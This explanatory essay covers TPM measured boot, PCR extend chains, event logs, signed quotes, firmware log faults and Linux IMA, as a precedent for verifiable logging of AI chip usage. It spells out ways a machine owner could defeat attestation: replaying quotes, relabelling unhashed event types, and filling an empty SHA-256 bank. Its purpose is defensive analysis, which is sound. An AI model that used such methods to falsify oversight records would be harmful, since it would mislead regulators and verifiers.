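# TPM measured boot and event logs as a precedent for logging the use of AI chips

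## How a hash register and a log form an append-only record

In measured boot, a computer that is starting up takes a fingerprint, or hash, of each piece of software and configuration before using it, and stores the fingerprints so that someone elsewhere can check them later. This depends on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that holds keys and hash registers and signs reports about them. A TPM can be a separate chip or firmware inside the processor, and most modern PCs and servers have one. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, publishes the specification and is still revising it. *TPM 2.0 Library* lists version 185, from March 2026, as the latest edition.

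The owner of AI chips may one day have to prove to a regulator, or to the other side of an agreement, how much computation those chips have done. The evidence would sit on machines that the owner runs, and the owner might want to understate the total. Engineers designed measured boot for another purpose, but they faced the same problem, since the machine under suspicion keeps the record. Measured boot is therefore a useful precedent, as a widely deployed hardware record that an outsider can check.

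Four parties take part. The owner controls the machine, including its disks, memory and network connection. A measuring agent, which may be firmware, an operating-system kernel or a circuit, selects what to record and sends the fingerprint to the TPM. The TPM stores and signs. The verifier, a remote party, requests the record and judges it. The owner and verifier often have the same interests. For example, *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024), an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a network operator who checks their own routers and switches for tampering. With an AI chip, the owner and verifier would have opposed interests, so some assumptions that are harmless for routers would need to be justified.

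### The extend operation

The registers in question are platform configuration registers (PCRs). A TPM has between eight and twenty-four of them, and each one holds a single hash value. A hash function H turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, 256 bits in the case of the common function SHA-256, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Software has no command for writing a chosen value into a PCR. It can only extend the register, which means handing the TPM a digest and having the TPM compute

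PCR_new = H(PCR_old || digest)

where || stands for joining two strings end to end. The digest is itself the hash of whatever the measuring agent is recording, usually a file or a block of code, and engineers call it a measurement. Apart from an extend, only a reset changes the register, by returning it to its starting value, normally a string of zeros. On an ordinary PC a reboot does this.

After three extends from zero, with digests m1, m2 and m3, the register holds H(H(H(0 || m1) || m2) || m3). Nobody can recover the digests from that value, so the machine also keeps an event log, a readable list of what the agent extended, in ordinary memory outside the TPM. The Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Event Log* explains that the log has richer content than the PCRs but should not be trusted on its own, and that the PCR contents serve to validate it.

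The verifier validates the log by recomputing the register value. It starts from the known starting value, applies the extend formula to each digest in the log in order, and compares the result with the value the TPM reports. Each new register value is computed from the old one and the next digest, so the final value depends on every digest and on their order. A 32-byte register can therefore protect a log of any length, and the TPM needs no more storage for a longer log. Fedorkow and colleagues note that a single PCR may cover dozens or even thousands of measurements.

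A toy version of the register replaces the hash with the function (31r + m) mod 10007, where r is the old register value, m is the new entry and "mod 10007" means the remainder after division by 10007. Suppose the register starts at 0 and records three entries: 120, 45 and 300. Its value becomes 120, then 31 × 120 + 45 = 3765. The third entry gives 31 × 3765 + 300 = 117,015, which leaves a remainder of 6938.

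| Log shown to the verifier | After entry 1 | After entry 2 | After entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 45, 300 (true) | 120 | 3765 | 6938 |
| 120, 300 (second entry dropped) | 120 | 4020 | – |
| 45, 120, 300 (first two swapped) | 45 | 1515 | 7237 |

The TPM reports 6938, so only the true log passes. The verifier detected both the deletion and the reordering without having watched the machine, even though the memory holding the log was unprotected.

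If the register holds 6938 and the log gives 4020, the verifier can tell that the log is wrong but cannot work out which entry is missing. The owner can also delete the whole log. The scheme reveals tampering but does not prevent it, so anyone who relies on such a record needs a rule for what to do when the log does not match or does not arrive. For routers, Fedorkow and colleagues say that the verifier should not trust the device.

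### Why a forged log does not match

The toy function is simple enough that it can detect accidental changes to the log but not deliberate forgery. The log 100, 665, 300 also gives 6938, and anyone can find it with pencil and paper, since 31 × 100 + 665 is again 3765. A forger can also bring the register to a chosen value by adding an entry. If the machine has recorded 120 and then 300, the register holds 4020, and a further entry of 2402 changes it to 6938, the same value the innocent history would give. A cryptographic hash is designed to make both kinds of forgery infeasible.

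*Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Sailer, Zhang and colleagues, 2004) is the IBM paper that extended measurement from the boot process to running Linux programs. It bases this point on the properties of the hash function but does not spell out the argument.

If two different logs end in the same register value, that value is, for each log, the hash of the previous register value joined to the last digest. If these hash inputs differ between the logs, the forger has found a collision, which is two different inputs with the same hash. If the inputs are the same, the previous register values match and so do the last digests, because both parts have a fixed length and the joined string can be split in only one place. The same argument then applies to the two logs with their last entries removed.

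If the logs have equal length, this walk backwards must reach a collision, because otherwise every entry would match and the logs would be identical. If the lengths differ, the walk can also end when the shorter log runs out. At that point the shorter log's register holds the starting value, and the longer log reaches the same value as the output of a hash. The forger then has an input that hashes to the starting value, called a preimage. For a well-behaved 256-bit hash function, finding a collision takes about 2^128 hash computations and finding a preimage takes about 2^256, both of which are infeasible.

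The log is only as secure as its hash function, and hash functions become less secure over time. TPM 1.2, the older generation, uses only SHA-1, for which researchers have demonstrated collisions, so Fedorkow and colleagues recommend TPM 2.0 with SHA-256. They warn that if someone can build an implant with the same hash as a legitimate file, the log entry and register value will be the same for both, and recomputing the register value from the log won't reveal the swap. Such a collision helps someone who can prepare both versions in advance. It is harder to hide an entry that is already in the register and that the forger did not choose. The operator of an AI cluster would write the software being measured, and so could prepare both versions.

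Checking the log against the register protects only the digests, but a log entry usually also has descriptive fields, which Fedorkow and colleagues call hints as to which event produced the measurement. If a description was not included in the hash, it can be changed and the log will still match the register. The verifier can rely on the readable part of an entry only if it can hash that part again and get the recorded digest.

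The verifier also needs every entry for the register. If one digest is missing, the recomputed value won't match the register, so the owner cannot supply only the relevant entries. The owner can still withhold the data behind a digest, because the recomputation uses only the digests. Fedorkow and colleagues suggest that a designer might give rare, high-value events their own PCR, separate from high-volume routine ones, so that a verifier can check the rare events without needing the whole log.

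### A later log contains the earlier one

A verifier who checks the same machine twice can confirm that the later log, if it matches the register, begins with the earlier log, entry for entry, which a single check cannot show. Suppose the first check finds n entries and a register value r, and nobody resets the register before the second. Between the checks, the register can change only through further extends, so its new value is the result of the first n digests followed by the new ones. By the argument above, a forger would need a collision or a preimage to produce a different log with that result.

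In the toy case, a verifier who checked the register after two entries would have seen 3765. When the three-entry log arrives later, recomputing it gives 3765 after the second entry and 6938 after the third. If the owner had removed the entry 45 in the meantime, the recomputation would no longer produce 3765.

The verifier needs to keep only the entry count n and the register value r, a few dozen bytes, rather than the old log. At the next check, it can start from r and request only the new entries. After each check, the owner can no longer change the earlier entries without that verifier detecting it. The owner's best chance to falsify an entry is therefore before the measuring agent extends the register with it.

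Sailer and colleagues applied the prefix property to a transaction between a customer and a web server. The customer checks the server before sending a request and again after receiving the answer. If the first list of measurements is a prefix of the second, the customer can see on the second list whatever the server loaded in between. The inference holds only within one epoch, the period between two resets. A server could load malicious software after the first check, run it, reboot, and then load exactly the software it had loaded before that check, which would rebuild the same prefix from zero. Sailer and colleagues recognized this problem and proposed adding a number to the log that increases at every boot.

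### How the verifier obtains the register value

This works only if the verifier learns the true register value, which has to pass through the owner's software and over a network. To solve this problem, the TPM signs a statement of the value, called a quote. The exchange described below is Sailer and colleagues' version, and the 2024 document keeps all its essentials.

1. The verifier generates a nonce, a fresh random number, and sends it to the machine with a list of the PCRs it wants to see. Sailer and colleagues used 160 bits; TPM 2.0 accepts up to 256.
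2. Software on the machine passes the request to the TPM. The TPM combines the current values of those PCRs with the nonce and signs the result with an attestation key, whose private half never leaves the TPM. This is the quote.
3. The software reads the event log out of memory and sends the log and the quote to the verifier.
4. The verifier checks the certificate for the attestation key, then the signature, then that the nonce in the quote is the one it sent.
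5. The verifier recomputes the register value from the log and compares it with the signed value.
6. If they agree, the verifier judges the entries themselves, usually by comparing them with reference values, digests known in advance to belong to acceptable code or configuration.

The log in this exchange is not signed, but the TPM's signature still protects it, because the hash value recomputed from the log must match the value the TPM signed. The software that relays the quote and the log can withhold or delay them, but any change to the quote makes its signature invalid, and any change to the log makes the recomputed value differ from the signed one.

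The nonce guards against replay, in which an owner presents old evidence as current. Without it, an owner could save a quote and a log from when the machine was clean and keep sending them. Sailer and colleagues observe that replaying an old log hides every measurement made since. The nonce must be unpredictable as well as new. An owner who can guess next week's nonce can have the TPM sign a quote containing it today, while the machine is still clean, then misbehave and send that quote next week.

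A dishonest owner might try to have the TPM sign a made-up quote. The standard prevents this by restricting the attestation key. Every statement that a TPM generates about itself begins with a fixed marker, and the TPM will not use a restricted key to sign outside data that begins with the same marker.

Register values are harder to verify while the log is still growing. A TPM 2.0 quote contains a single digest over all the selected PCRs, so software must read the individual values in a separate step. If the measuring agent extends a register between the two steps, the values won't match the quote, even though nobody has tampered with them. Software usually handles this by reading the registers before and after the quote and confirming that they haven't changed, or by comparing the values with the quote locally and repeating the process until they match. Such mismatches seldom occur with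 a boot log, which is finished by the time anyone requests it, but they would occur constantly with a log that receives entries all day.

### Tying the signature to one machine

A valid signature shows that some TPM produced the quote, but the verifier also needs to know which one. A compromised machine could pass the verifier's nonce to a clean machine, collect a valid quote there, and return it as its own. Sailer and colleagues call this masquerading. Their defence is a certificate in which a trusted party states that the attestation key belongs to the TPM in a particular system. The verifier checks that the certificate names the system it meant to check and that the issuer has not revoked the certificate.

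For network equipment, Fedorkow and colleagues tie the quote more closely to the device that sends it. The manufacturer installs two keys at the factory, an identity key to identify the device and an attestation key to sign quotes, and issues a certificate for each that includes the device's serial number. The verifier opens an encrypted connection authenticated by the identity key, receives a quote signed by the attestation key, and checks that both certificates name the same device and come from the same manufacturer. If they don't, somebody may be relaying quotes from another device.

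This ties a quote to a TPM, but the TPM's link to a particular machine is only as strong as the hardware that attaches it. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that someone who moves a genuine TPM into a counterfeit device may produce evidence that a verifier cannot distinguish from the real thing, and they ask the device's owner to provide some physical protection. Sailer and colleagues exclude direct hardware attacks from their threat model. Both choices make sense when the owner wants the check to work, but an owner who is the one being examined has a motive to tamper with the hardware.

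Signature algorithms weaken over time, as hash algorithms do. Version 185 of the TPM 2.0 specification adds algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, including ML-DSA for attestation keys, according to Trusted Computing Group's *New spec implements PQC measures to mitigate quantum attacks* (2026). The choice of signature algorithm matters more to a party that wants to rely on quotes as evidence years later than to a router's operator, who acts on a quote within seconds and then no longer needs it.

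### Recording is not blocking

Measured boot differs from secure boot, though people often confuse them and many machines run both. Secure boot checks each component against a signature or an approved hash before starting it, and stops the boot if the check fails. It produces no evidence for anyone outside the machine. Measured boot, which Sailer and colleagues call trusted boot, records each component's digest in the register and then starts the component, whatever it is. The machine can therefore enter a bad state, and the verifier judges that state afterwards.

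Sailer and colleagues preferred the record for two reasons. Different remote parties have different requirements, so no single list of permitted software would suit them all. And if outsiders could dictate what a machine may boot, they could mount a denial-of-service attack by keeping it from booting. The drawback is that a bad component still runs, and everything on the machine is exposed to it until a verifier notices. They call the result "retrospective assurance".

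The record is useful only if the measuring agent extends the register with a component's digest before that component gets control. Malicious code then starts with its digest already in the register, and it can add further digests but cannot remove that one. Each boot stage measures the next in this way, starting from a first piece of code that nothing measures. Fedorkow and colleagues state that the verifier must assume the first measurement is correct, and that neither the TPM nor its supplier can provide assurance about the code that makes it.

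Like measured boot, a usage log for AI chips would record what the chip does without restricting it. The log would make computation hard to deny later, but enforcing a limit on the amount of computation would require a separate mechanism or a penalty after the fact.

### What a matching log leaves open

When the signature, the nonce and the recomputation all check out, the log is what Fedorkow and colleagues call an accurate view of "what was placed into the PCR". This establishes only what went into the register, while a verifier usually wants to know what actually happened.

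A log that matches the register does not show that the reported events happened. The TPM usually receives only a 32-byte digest, which it hashes into the register. It cannot determine whether the digest belongs to a program that ran, a program that sat on the disk, or nothing at all. Sailer and colleagues acknowledge that a corrupted system can extend the register with values of its own choosing. They also give an example in which the measuring agent is not corrupted. The agent measures the Apache web server's standard configuration file, and the log shows the expected digest. But an administrator may have started Apache with a command-line option that loads a different file, a link in the file system may have led the server to another file, or the file may have changed between measurement and loading. Similarly, a usage log could record 45 units of work when the chip did 450, and the register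 would protect that incorrect entry from undetected changes.

A match also does not show that the agent reported every event. The register detects the removal of an entry that the agent extended into it, but an event that the agent never extended leaves no trace in the register or the log. Such omissions can come from a dishonest agent or from the limits of an honest one. Sailer and colleagues, for instance, assume that kernel code changes only when the kernel loads or unloads a module, and they set aside the case in which a device overwrites the kernel directly in memory. Completeness therefore depends on the measuring agent and its position in the machine, because the cryptography protects an entry only from the moment the agent extends it.

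The chain also doesn't record when each extend happened, only the order. Fedorkow and colleagues state that their procedure provides no direct link between the time of an event and the time of its attestation. A TPM 2.0 quote includes a reading of the TPM's own clock, but that reading dates only the quote, not the individual entries. A verifier can narrow down when an entry was extended by requesting quotes often. If an entry is absent from Monday's log and present in Tuesday's, and no reset came between, the agent extended it between the two quotes. The estimate is only as precise as the interval between quotes, and an agent that held an event back for a day before extending it would shift the apparent date by a day.

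Boot logs contain little timing information, partly by design. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, documentation for a widely used open-source firmware project, tells firmware writers not to measure anything that changes from one boot to the next, such as the system clock, the boot count, the reason for the last reset and nonces. This rule suits booting because a verifier would like the same software to produce the same register value every time. The verifier can then compare that value with a known good one and needs the log only if they differ. Measuring even one timestamp would change the register value at every boot. A record of how much a chip computed, and when, would consist largely of values that change.

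## The firmware boot log in PCs and servers

On a PC or server, the first measuring agent is the firmware, the program on the motherboard that starts the hardware and loads the operating system. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) defines what the firmware must measure, which PCR receives each measurement and how the log records it. Manufacturers have shipped machines that break these rules, apparently by mistake. Designers of a usage log can learn as much from these faults as from the rules.

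### From the first code to the kernel

The chain starts with a small piece of code, often held in read-only memory, that the owner should not be able to alter. On some machines the processor measures this code before running it, which is one function of Intel's Boot Guard. The code extends its version identifier into PCR 0, measures the main firmware into the same register, and then starts that firmware.

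The main firmware then measures the drivers on plug-in cards, the settings, the order of boot devices and finally the boot loader, the program that loads the operating system. The table shows where these measurements go. Its last column counts the log entries from one boot of an Intel PC running Ubuntu Linux. The open-source networking project strongSwan published the full log on its page *PCR Boot Events*.

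| PCR | What the firmware extends into it | Entries in strongSwan's log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The manufacturer's firmware code | 8 |
| 1 | Hardware configuration and firmware settings | 19 |
| 2 | Drivers and programs from plug-in cards | 10 |
| 3 | Settings of those drivers | 1 |
| 4 | Boot loader code and boot attempts | 6 |
| 5 | Boot loader settings and the disk's partition table | 2 |
| 6 | Whatever the manufacturer chooses | 1 |
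| 7 | Secure boot policy | 9 |

These registers account for 56 of the 136 extended entries. Boot loaders extended the other 80 into PCRs 8, 9 and 14. One of them, GRUB, measured its commands into PCR 8 and the files it read into PCR 9, including the Linux kernel (entry 132), which took control after GRUB.

The allocation separates code from settings, and the manufacturer's parts from the owner's. PCR 0 should change only when the manufacturer's firmware changes, whereas PCR 2 changes when the owner fits a different card. An AI accelerator on a plug-in card would fall under PCR 2. The Trusted Computing Group recommends that the computer's firmware request a measurement of the card's own firmware, if the card supports this, and extend the result into PCR 2. The group also warns that software may update a card's firmware while the operating system runs, which leaves the log entry out of date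 until the next boot.

PCR 4 can record several attempts to boot. If one device fails, the firmware tries the next and keeps recording in the same register. The Trusted Computing Group tells verifiers not to disregard code from a failed attempt, because that code ran before any later attempt. A malicious loader could take control and then extend the register with entries that make its own attempt look like a failure.

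Some PCR 1 measurements are optional, and the manufacturer may let the owner turn them off. The firmware must then measure a list of which ones are on and which are off. The log therefore shows which measurements were turned off, and turning one off changes PCR 1. A log of AI chip use with optional parts would need the same rule.

### The separator

Before the firmware first tries to start a boot loader, it extends a separator into each of PCRs 0 to 7. The separator is the digest of a fixed four-byte value, either all zeros or all ones. Software that starts later can only add entries after the separator, so the verifier can tell which entries come from the firmware stage.

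On strongSwan's machine, PCRs 3 and 6 received only a separator, and both ended with the same value, which begins 3D458CFE. Anyone can reproduce it by hashing four zero bytes with SHA-256 and extending the result into a register of zeros.

A PCR can receive more entries after its separator. In strongSwan's log, the separator for PCR 7 is entry 14, while the others are entries 43 to 49. The PCR 7 entries before the separator give the secure boot policy, and those after it record which trusted key approved each program that the firmware started. PCR 4 also receives the boot loader's digest after its separator.

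If the firmware cannot make one of its required measurements, it must signal the failure by extending a different separator, the digest of the number 1, into all eight registers. Software that runs later cannot undo this, so it cannot bring the registers to the values of a normal boot.

### The fields of a log entry

Each entry has five fields. Trusted Computing Group gives a worked example of a separator for PCR 2 on a machine that uses both SHA-1 and SHA-256:

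| Field | Content in the example | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| PCR index | 2 | 4 |
| Event type | 4, the code for a separator | 4 |
| Digests | The number of digests, then an algorithm code and a digest for each hash function | 60 |
| Data size | 4 | 4 |
| Data | Four zero bytes | 4 |

The log also holds entries that the firmware never extends. The Trusted Computing Group calls their content "valuable but untrusted information". The first entry in every log is one of these. It gives the version of the log format and lists the hash functions in use.

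The verifier needs another unextended entry to choose the starting value for its recomputation. A TPM assigns privilege levels, called localities, to the components that send it commands. If the processor measures the firmware from a privileged locality, PCR 0 starts from a value other than all zeros. strongSwan's log has an entry giving locality 3. If the owner altered this entry, the recomputed value would not match the register, but most unextended entries have no such check.

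### From register values to single facts

The simplest way to use a PCR is to compare its value with a known good one. The Trusted Computing Group considers the raw value insufficient for remote checks but sufficient for sealing, in which a TPM releases a secret only while certain PCRs hold the values they held when the owner stored it.

Harmless changes can alter a PCR's value. On strongSwan's machine, GRUB extended the text of its whole boot menu, which listed kernel versions 5.13.0-44 and 5.13.0-41, into PCR 8. If the owner deleted the older kernel, PCR 8 would change even though the machine still booted the newer one. Under early versions of the specification, PCR 4 changed when somebody left an unbootable disc in the drive.

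The number of acceptable register values also multiplies with each driver that has more than one acceptable version. strongSwan's PCR 2 covers nine drivers. If each had three acceptable versions, the register would have 3^9 = 19,683 acceptable values, even if the drivers were always in the same order. A verifier who reads the log needs only 27 digests, three for each driver.

The Trusted Computing Group tries to keep the values comparable by barring serial numbers and clock values from the configuration registers. The 2023 specification lets the firmware reserve a separate area of the TPM's non-volatile storage for such data, extend it with serial numbers or one-time values, and have the TPM certify the result much as it signs a quote. The boot registers can then stay the same from one boot to the next while a second chain covers the data that varies. This arrangement would also suit a usage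 log.

With a log, the verifier can recompute the register and then check a single fact, such as whether secure boot was on. That setting is measured into PCR 7. strongSwan's log lists five settings for PCR 7 before the separator, and the first is 53 bytes long. The specified layout has a 16-byte identifier, two 8-byte lengths, a name with two bytes per character, and a value. The identifier and lengths take 32 bytes and the name "SecureBoot" takes 20, which leaves one byte for the value, on or off.

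*A Bad Dream* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2018), a study of TPM weaknesses, prints the log of an Intel mini PC, which contains the same five settings. Their sizes are 52, 36, 38, 36 and 38 bytes, which the layout requires for the secure boot flag and the four key lists if every value is empty. The machine apparently had no secure boot keys. A verifier can establish this without knowing anything about its drivers or kernel.

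As with any readable field, the verifier must check the secure boot setting against the entry's digest. It should also accept the setting only from an entry before the separator. Otherwise, after a machine started with secure boot off, malicious software could extend a second entry showing it as on.

### Logs that do not match their registers

In *Reconstructing an invalid TPM event log* (2023), Matthew Garrett, writing as mjg59, described a machine whose log did not match PCR 7, so he could not tell whether secure boot had been on. The log contained an unexpected entry labelled "Boot Guard Measured S-CRTM", a label that strongSwan's log also has in PCR 0. Garrett had previously seen that label only in PCR 0, but some versions of Boot Guard also measure their policy into PCR 7.

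Boot Guard makes these measurements before the firmware runs, when no log exists yet. The firmware has to calculate the same digests afterwards and write the log entries. The Trusted Computing Group permits this because the earliest code runs with few resources. On Garrett's machine, the firmware calculated a different digest for PCR 7 from the one Boot Guard had sent to the TPM.

To find the true digest, Garrett recorded the signals between the processor and the TPM. The TPM shared wires with the firmware's memory chip, and the board had a connector for reprogramming that chip. He attached a logic analyser to the connector, filtered out the memory chip's traffic and searched the rest for the extend command's code. He found two extends from locality 3, one for PCR 0 and one for PCR 7. The PCR 0 digest agreed with the log, but the PCR 7 digest did not. When he put the recorded PCR 7 digest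 into the log, the recomputation matched.

Han and colleagues found a different fault while testing whether they could reset PCRs and rebuild their values from the log. On a GIGABYTE Q170M-MK board, the rebuilt values of PCRs 0 and 2 were wrong. The firmware had logged two entries, its version identifier and a block of firmware code, without extending either into a PCR. The digest for the version identifier was twenty zero bytes, and the digest for the code also contained long runs of zeros, which are very unlikely in the output of a hash function.

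Han and colleagues also found a Lenovo ThinkCentre m93p whose PCR 4 value differed from that of other machines with the same boot loader. Its separator was the digest of all ones, although the rules for its firmware and TPM version required all zeros. They judged that this did not immediately harm security but could complicate administering many machines. The fault would mislead a verifier who compares raw register values, while one who recomputes the value from the log would get a match and see the unusual separator.

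### What a verifier can conclude from a mismatch

Garrett points out that a mismatch does not identify the wrong entry, so the verifier cannot trust any event logged for that PCR. A mismatch in one PCR does not affect the others, so Garrett's log for PCR 0 would still be usable if it matched PCR 0.

A verifier also can't tell from a mismatch alone what caused it. GIGABYTE's firmware logged entries that it never extended into the TPM, and an owner who invented an entry would produce the same mismatch. But firmware faults tend to recur, so the verifier can buy the same model, install the same firmware and check whether the same entry fails. If it does, the fault explains that mismatch, but the owner could still have changed other entries in the log.

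Garrett's repair suggests a solution to this problem. If replacing one digest makes the whole log match the register, the replacement and all the other digests are correct, because finding a false log that matches would require breaking the hash function. A verifier could therefore accept a correction even from an owner it distrusts. Garrett planned to build this correction into his checking software. The match confirmed the digest but did not show what data it represented, and Garrett could not calculate it himself because he found no public documentation of what Boot Guard had hashed.

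Ignoring PCR 7 on every machine of the affected model would be much less safe. A company securing its own computers has little reason to exploit such an exception, but an owner who wants to hide how its AI chips are used would have a reason to buy that model. The rules for a usage log would therefore have to limit each exception to a specific digest that the verifier can test.

Timing can also cause mismatches between the log and the register without any tampering. The firmware may measure events after the operating system has collected the log, and it puts copies of these in a second table. A verifier who receives only the first table will lack those entries. Software that runs later in the boot writes to the log and the register in two separate steps, and the TPM may produce a quote between them. The Trusted Computing Group recommends writing to the log first. The log then has at most one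 extra entry, and the verifier can leave it out and repeat the check. If the software wrote to the register first, the register would contain a digest that was missing from the log.

### Fields that the digest does not cover

What the digest covers depends on the event type. For a separator or a configuration setting, the firmware hashes the data field. For code, it hashes the code itself and uses the data field for a description, such as where it loaded the code from. The two entries labelled "ACPI DATA" in strongSwan's log have such descriptions, which the digest does not protect.

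The digest does not cover the event type, so an attacker can change the types of log entries and the log will still match the register. Suppose a machine starts with secure boot off. Malicious software later extends PCR 7 with the digest of a false setting that shows secure boot as on, followed by a second separator. It then edits the log in memory, changing the types of the true setting and the true separator to ones that the verifier skips. Every digest is still present and in order, so the log matches the register. A verifier that selects entries by type would find only one secure boot setting, "on", before what looks like the first separator.

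The verifier can prevent this by recognizing the separator by its digest, a known constant, and treating the first occurrence as the end of the firmware's settings, whatever its label. It can also reject a log with an unexpected event type in that part of PCR 7. Both defences require the verifier's developer to know which fields the digest leaves out.

The digest does not cover the PCR index either, but the index needs no such care, because if somebody moves an entry to another register, neither register will match the log. But nothing protects the order of entries across different registers. The Trusted Computing Group gives an example with events A, B and D in PCR 2 and event C in PCR 3. The entries are not numbered, so C could appear at any of four places in the log and both registers would still match. If a usage log recorded training jobs in one register and settings changes in another,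 a verifier could not tell which settings applied to which job.

### A register bank that the firmware leaves empty

A TPM 2.0 can keep several complete sets of PCRs, called banks, one for each hash function. A machine with SHA-1 and SHA-256 banks has two versions of each PCR, so a log entry can contain more than one digest. The quote specifies which bank it covers.

CVE-2021-42299 is a publicly catalogued security flaw in the firmware of Microsoft's Surface Pro 3 tablet. When both the SHA-1 and SHA-256 banks were on, some firmware versions extended only the SHA-1 bank. The SHA-256 registers still held their starting values when the operating system took over, and any software with access to the TPM could extend them.

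An attacker could therefore start the tablet with malicious software and then extend the SHA-256 bank with the digests of a clean boot, including the separators. The TPM would sign a genuine quote of those registers, and the log of the clean boot would match it. The attacker would not need to break a hash function, steal a key or reset a register. A verifier who followed the usual advice to prefer SHA-256 would rely on the very bank that the attacker had filled.

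The fault was that the firmware could choose one bank while the TPM offered both to the verifier. The Trusted Computing Group's rule closes this gap by requiring the firmware to extend every measurement into all the banks that the TPM has allocated. If the firmware lacks the hash function for a bank, it must turn that bank off before it starts measuring.

A verifier can partly protect itself by asking for quotes of both banks and checking that the two digests in each log entry belong to the same data or the same known program. If it only matched each bank separately, an attacker could write log entries that pair a true SHA-1 digest with a false SHA-256 digest.

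The flaw applies to any register that a verifier accepts but the measuring agent does not fill. If an AI chip offered sixteen signed registers and its measuring circuit used four, software could write a false but plausible history into one of the other twelve. To prevent this, the chip would have to let only the measuring circuit write to its signed usage registers, or the verifier would have to reject the other twelve.

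### Lessons for a new log format

A new format could make the digest cover every field. The measuring agent would write out the complete entry, with the register index, a sequence number, the event type, the length and the data, and extend the register with the entry's hash. For a large program, the data field would contain the program's digest. Nobody could then relabel an entry undetected, and the sequence numbers would fix the order of entries across registers. Sequence numbers would be awkward in a boot log, where one additional entry would renumber all the later ones and change their digests. This would matter little in a usage log, where the values change anyway.

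The format should also have only one way to write each entry. The firmware specification permits two separators with the same meaning for TPM 2.0. The log stores numbers with the least significant byte first, while the TPM's commands put the most significant byte first, so firmware must convert between them. The first entry follows an older layout than the rest, so that older software can read it.

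The program that produced strongSwan's listing appears to have misread that older layout. The listing shows three unextended entries at the top, the first with no data and the second with 37 bytes. In the old layout, the first entry has a SHA-1 digest field of twenty zero bytes. A program written for the new layout would read the first eight of those bytes as the end of an empty entry and the other twelve as the start of a second entry, to which it would then assign the true data size, 37. This reproduces the listing exactly, so the log probably has only two unextended entries. The error was harmless because neither reading affects a register. In a usage log, two programs that read the same bytes differently could compute different totals.

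Written rules did not prevent these faults, so somebody has to test the finished machines. Starting a machine, requesting a quote and recomputing every register would have exposed both the GIGABYTE fault and the one that Garrett found. A tester who checked only the SHA-1 bank would have missed the Surface fault, and recomputing the registers would not have exposed the wrong separator in the Lenovo log, because the log would have matched them. A useful test therefore has to cover every bank and compare the log entries with the specification as well as with the registers. A test of a usage log would also have to run a job of known size and check the amount recorded.

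## Linux IMA: logging programs while the system runs

The firmware's log stops growing once the machine has booted, but a server may then run for months. Under the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), the Linux kernel takes over the measuring and adds an entry when it loads a program it has not recorded before. Among TPM records, this one most resembles a log of AI chip use, because it grows while the machine works.

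Sailer and colleagues built the first version of IMA in 2004 for a Red Hat 9.0 system, and it is now part of the standard Linux kernel. Menzel (2022) told the kernel developers that Debian, a widely used Linux distribution, had built IMA into its kernels since version 5.13.9, and that starting it took about 33 milliseconds on one laptop. The owner still has to choose a policy listing the kinds of file to measure, so a machine can have IMA and record almost nothing.

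### From a file to a log entry

During boot, a few components start in a nearly fixed order, but a running operating system loads hundreds of programs and libraries in an order that depends on what its users do. Two servers could run the same 250 files in different orders and end up with different register values, so the verifier cannot compare the value with a known good one and always needs the list of loaded files.

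In the 2004 design, a new program enters the list in five steps:

1. Some process asks the kernel to load a file into memory as executable code.
2. The kernel computes the SHA-1 hash of the whole file.
3. If the hash is new, the kernel appends it to a list in its own memory, along with the file's name.
4. The kernel extends the hash into a PCR.
5. The kernel lets the file load.

Shared libraries go through the same steps, because Linux loads them as executable code too. Kernel modules are pieces of code that Linux adds to the running kernel. Sailer and colleagues preferred to hash a module after it had reached the kernel's memory, so that a flaw in the program that fetches modules from the disk could not falsify the measurement.

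Scripts are harder to capture because an interpreter such as the bash shell opens them as ordinary files. The kernel can detect that the interpreter started, but not that the file it opened contains a program. Sailer and colleagues changed bash to request a measurement of each script before running it, which added 60 to 70 entries when they booted a desktop system. They expected Perl and Java to need similar changes. Much AI training code is written in Python, which also runs through an interpreter, so a list that covers only executable code would include the Python interpreter but omit the training scripts.

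Sailer and colleagues did not try to measure data that changes constantly, such as a bookshop's database of orders. They considered such measurements useless because the verifier could not predict which values would be acceptable. A verifier of a usage log, however, would aim to read an amount that nobody could predict, rather than match it against a reference value.

The verifier also has to know that the kernel measures programs. The first entry, number 0, represents the boot process and connects the list to the boot measurements. The verifier can identify the kernel from those measurements, and it should reject any kernel that lacks the measuring code.

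Today's kernel keeps this structure but protects more of each entry. In the 2004 version, the digest covered only the file's contents, so anybody who could edit the list could change a program's name in it without detection. *IMA Event Log*, part of the IMA documentation, describes newer formats in which the digest covers both the file's hash and the path the kernel used to reach the file. That path may be a link, so it does not always give the file's real location. By default, the kernel extends these digests into PCR 10.

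Some kernels, however, extend the SHA-256 bank with a SHA-1 digest followed by twelve zero bytes. A forger who could find two entries with the same SHA-1 digest would therefore defeat a quote from this bank as well as one from the SHA-1 bank. Other kernels compute a separate SHA-256 digest of the entry. The verifier has to know which method a machine uses, both to recompute the register and to judge how strongly a match supports the log.

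### Checking a list that is still growing

The kernel writes each entry to the list before it extends the register, the order the Trusted Computing Group recommends for boot software. It finishes both steps for one entry before starting the next, so the list and the register stay in the same order. New entries can still arrive after the quote is taken and before the list is read, so the list may include several entries that the quote doesn't cover.

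According to the IMA documentation, the verifier should recompute the register entry by entry until the value matches the quote, then ignore any remaining entries. If the list has 5,003 entries and the values match after entry 5,001, the verifier accepts the first 5,001 and leaves the other two for the next check. In the 2004 design, a program does not start until its entry is in the register, so the programs in those two entries had not started when the quote was made.

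The IMA documentation also recommends starting each check from the register value confirmed at the previous one, since a long-running machine will eventually have measured most of its files and will add few new entries.

### The rootkit test

A rootkit is a set of tools that an intruder installs to keep control of a machine and stay hidden, often by replacing standard programs with altered copies. Sailer and colleagues tested their system with lrk5, a rootkit popular at the time. They recorded a clean machine, ran the attack and recorded the machine again.

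On the clean machine, entry 110 recorded syslogd, the program that writes the system's activity logs. After the attack, entry 110 remained, but entry 525 recorded a second syslogd with a different digest. The rootkit had replaced the program with a Trojan version, and the kernel had measured that version when it started.

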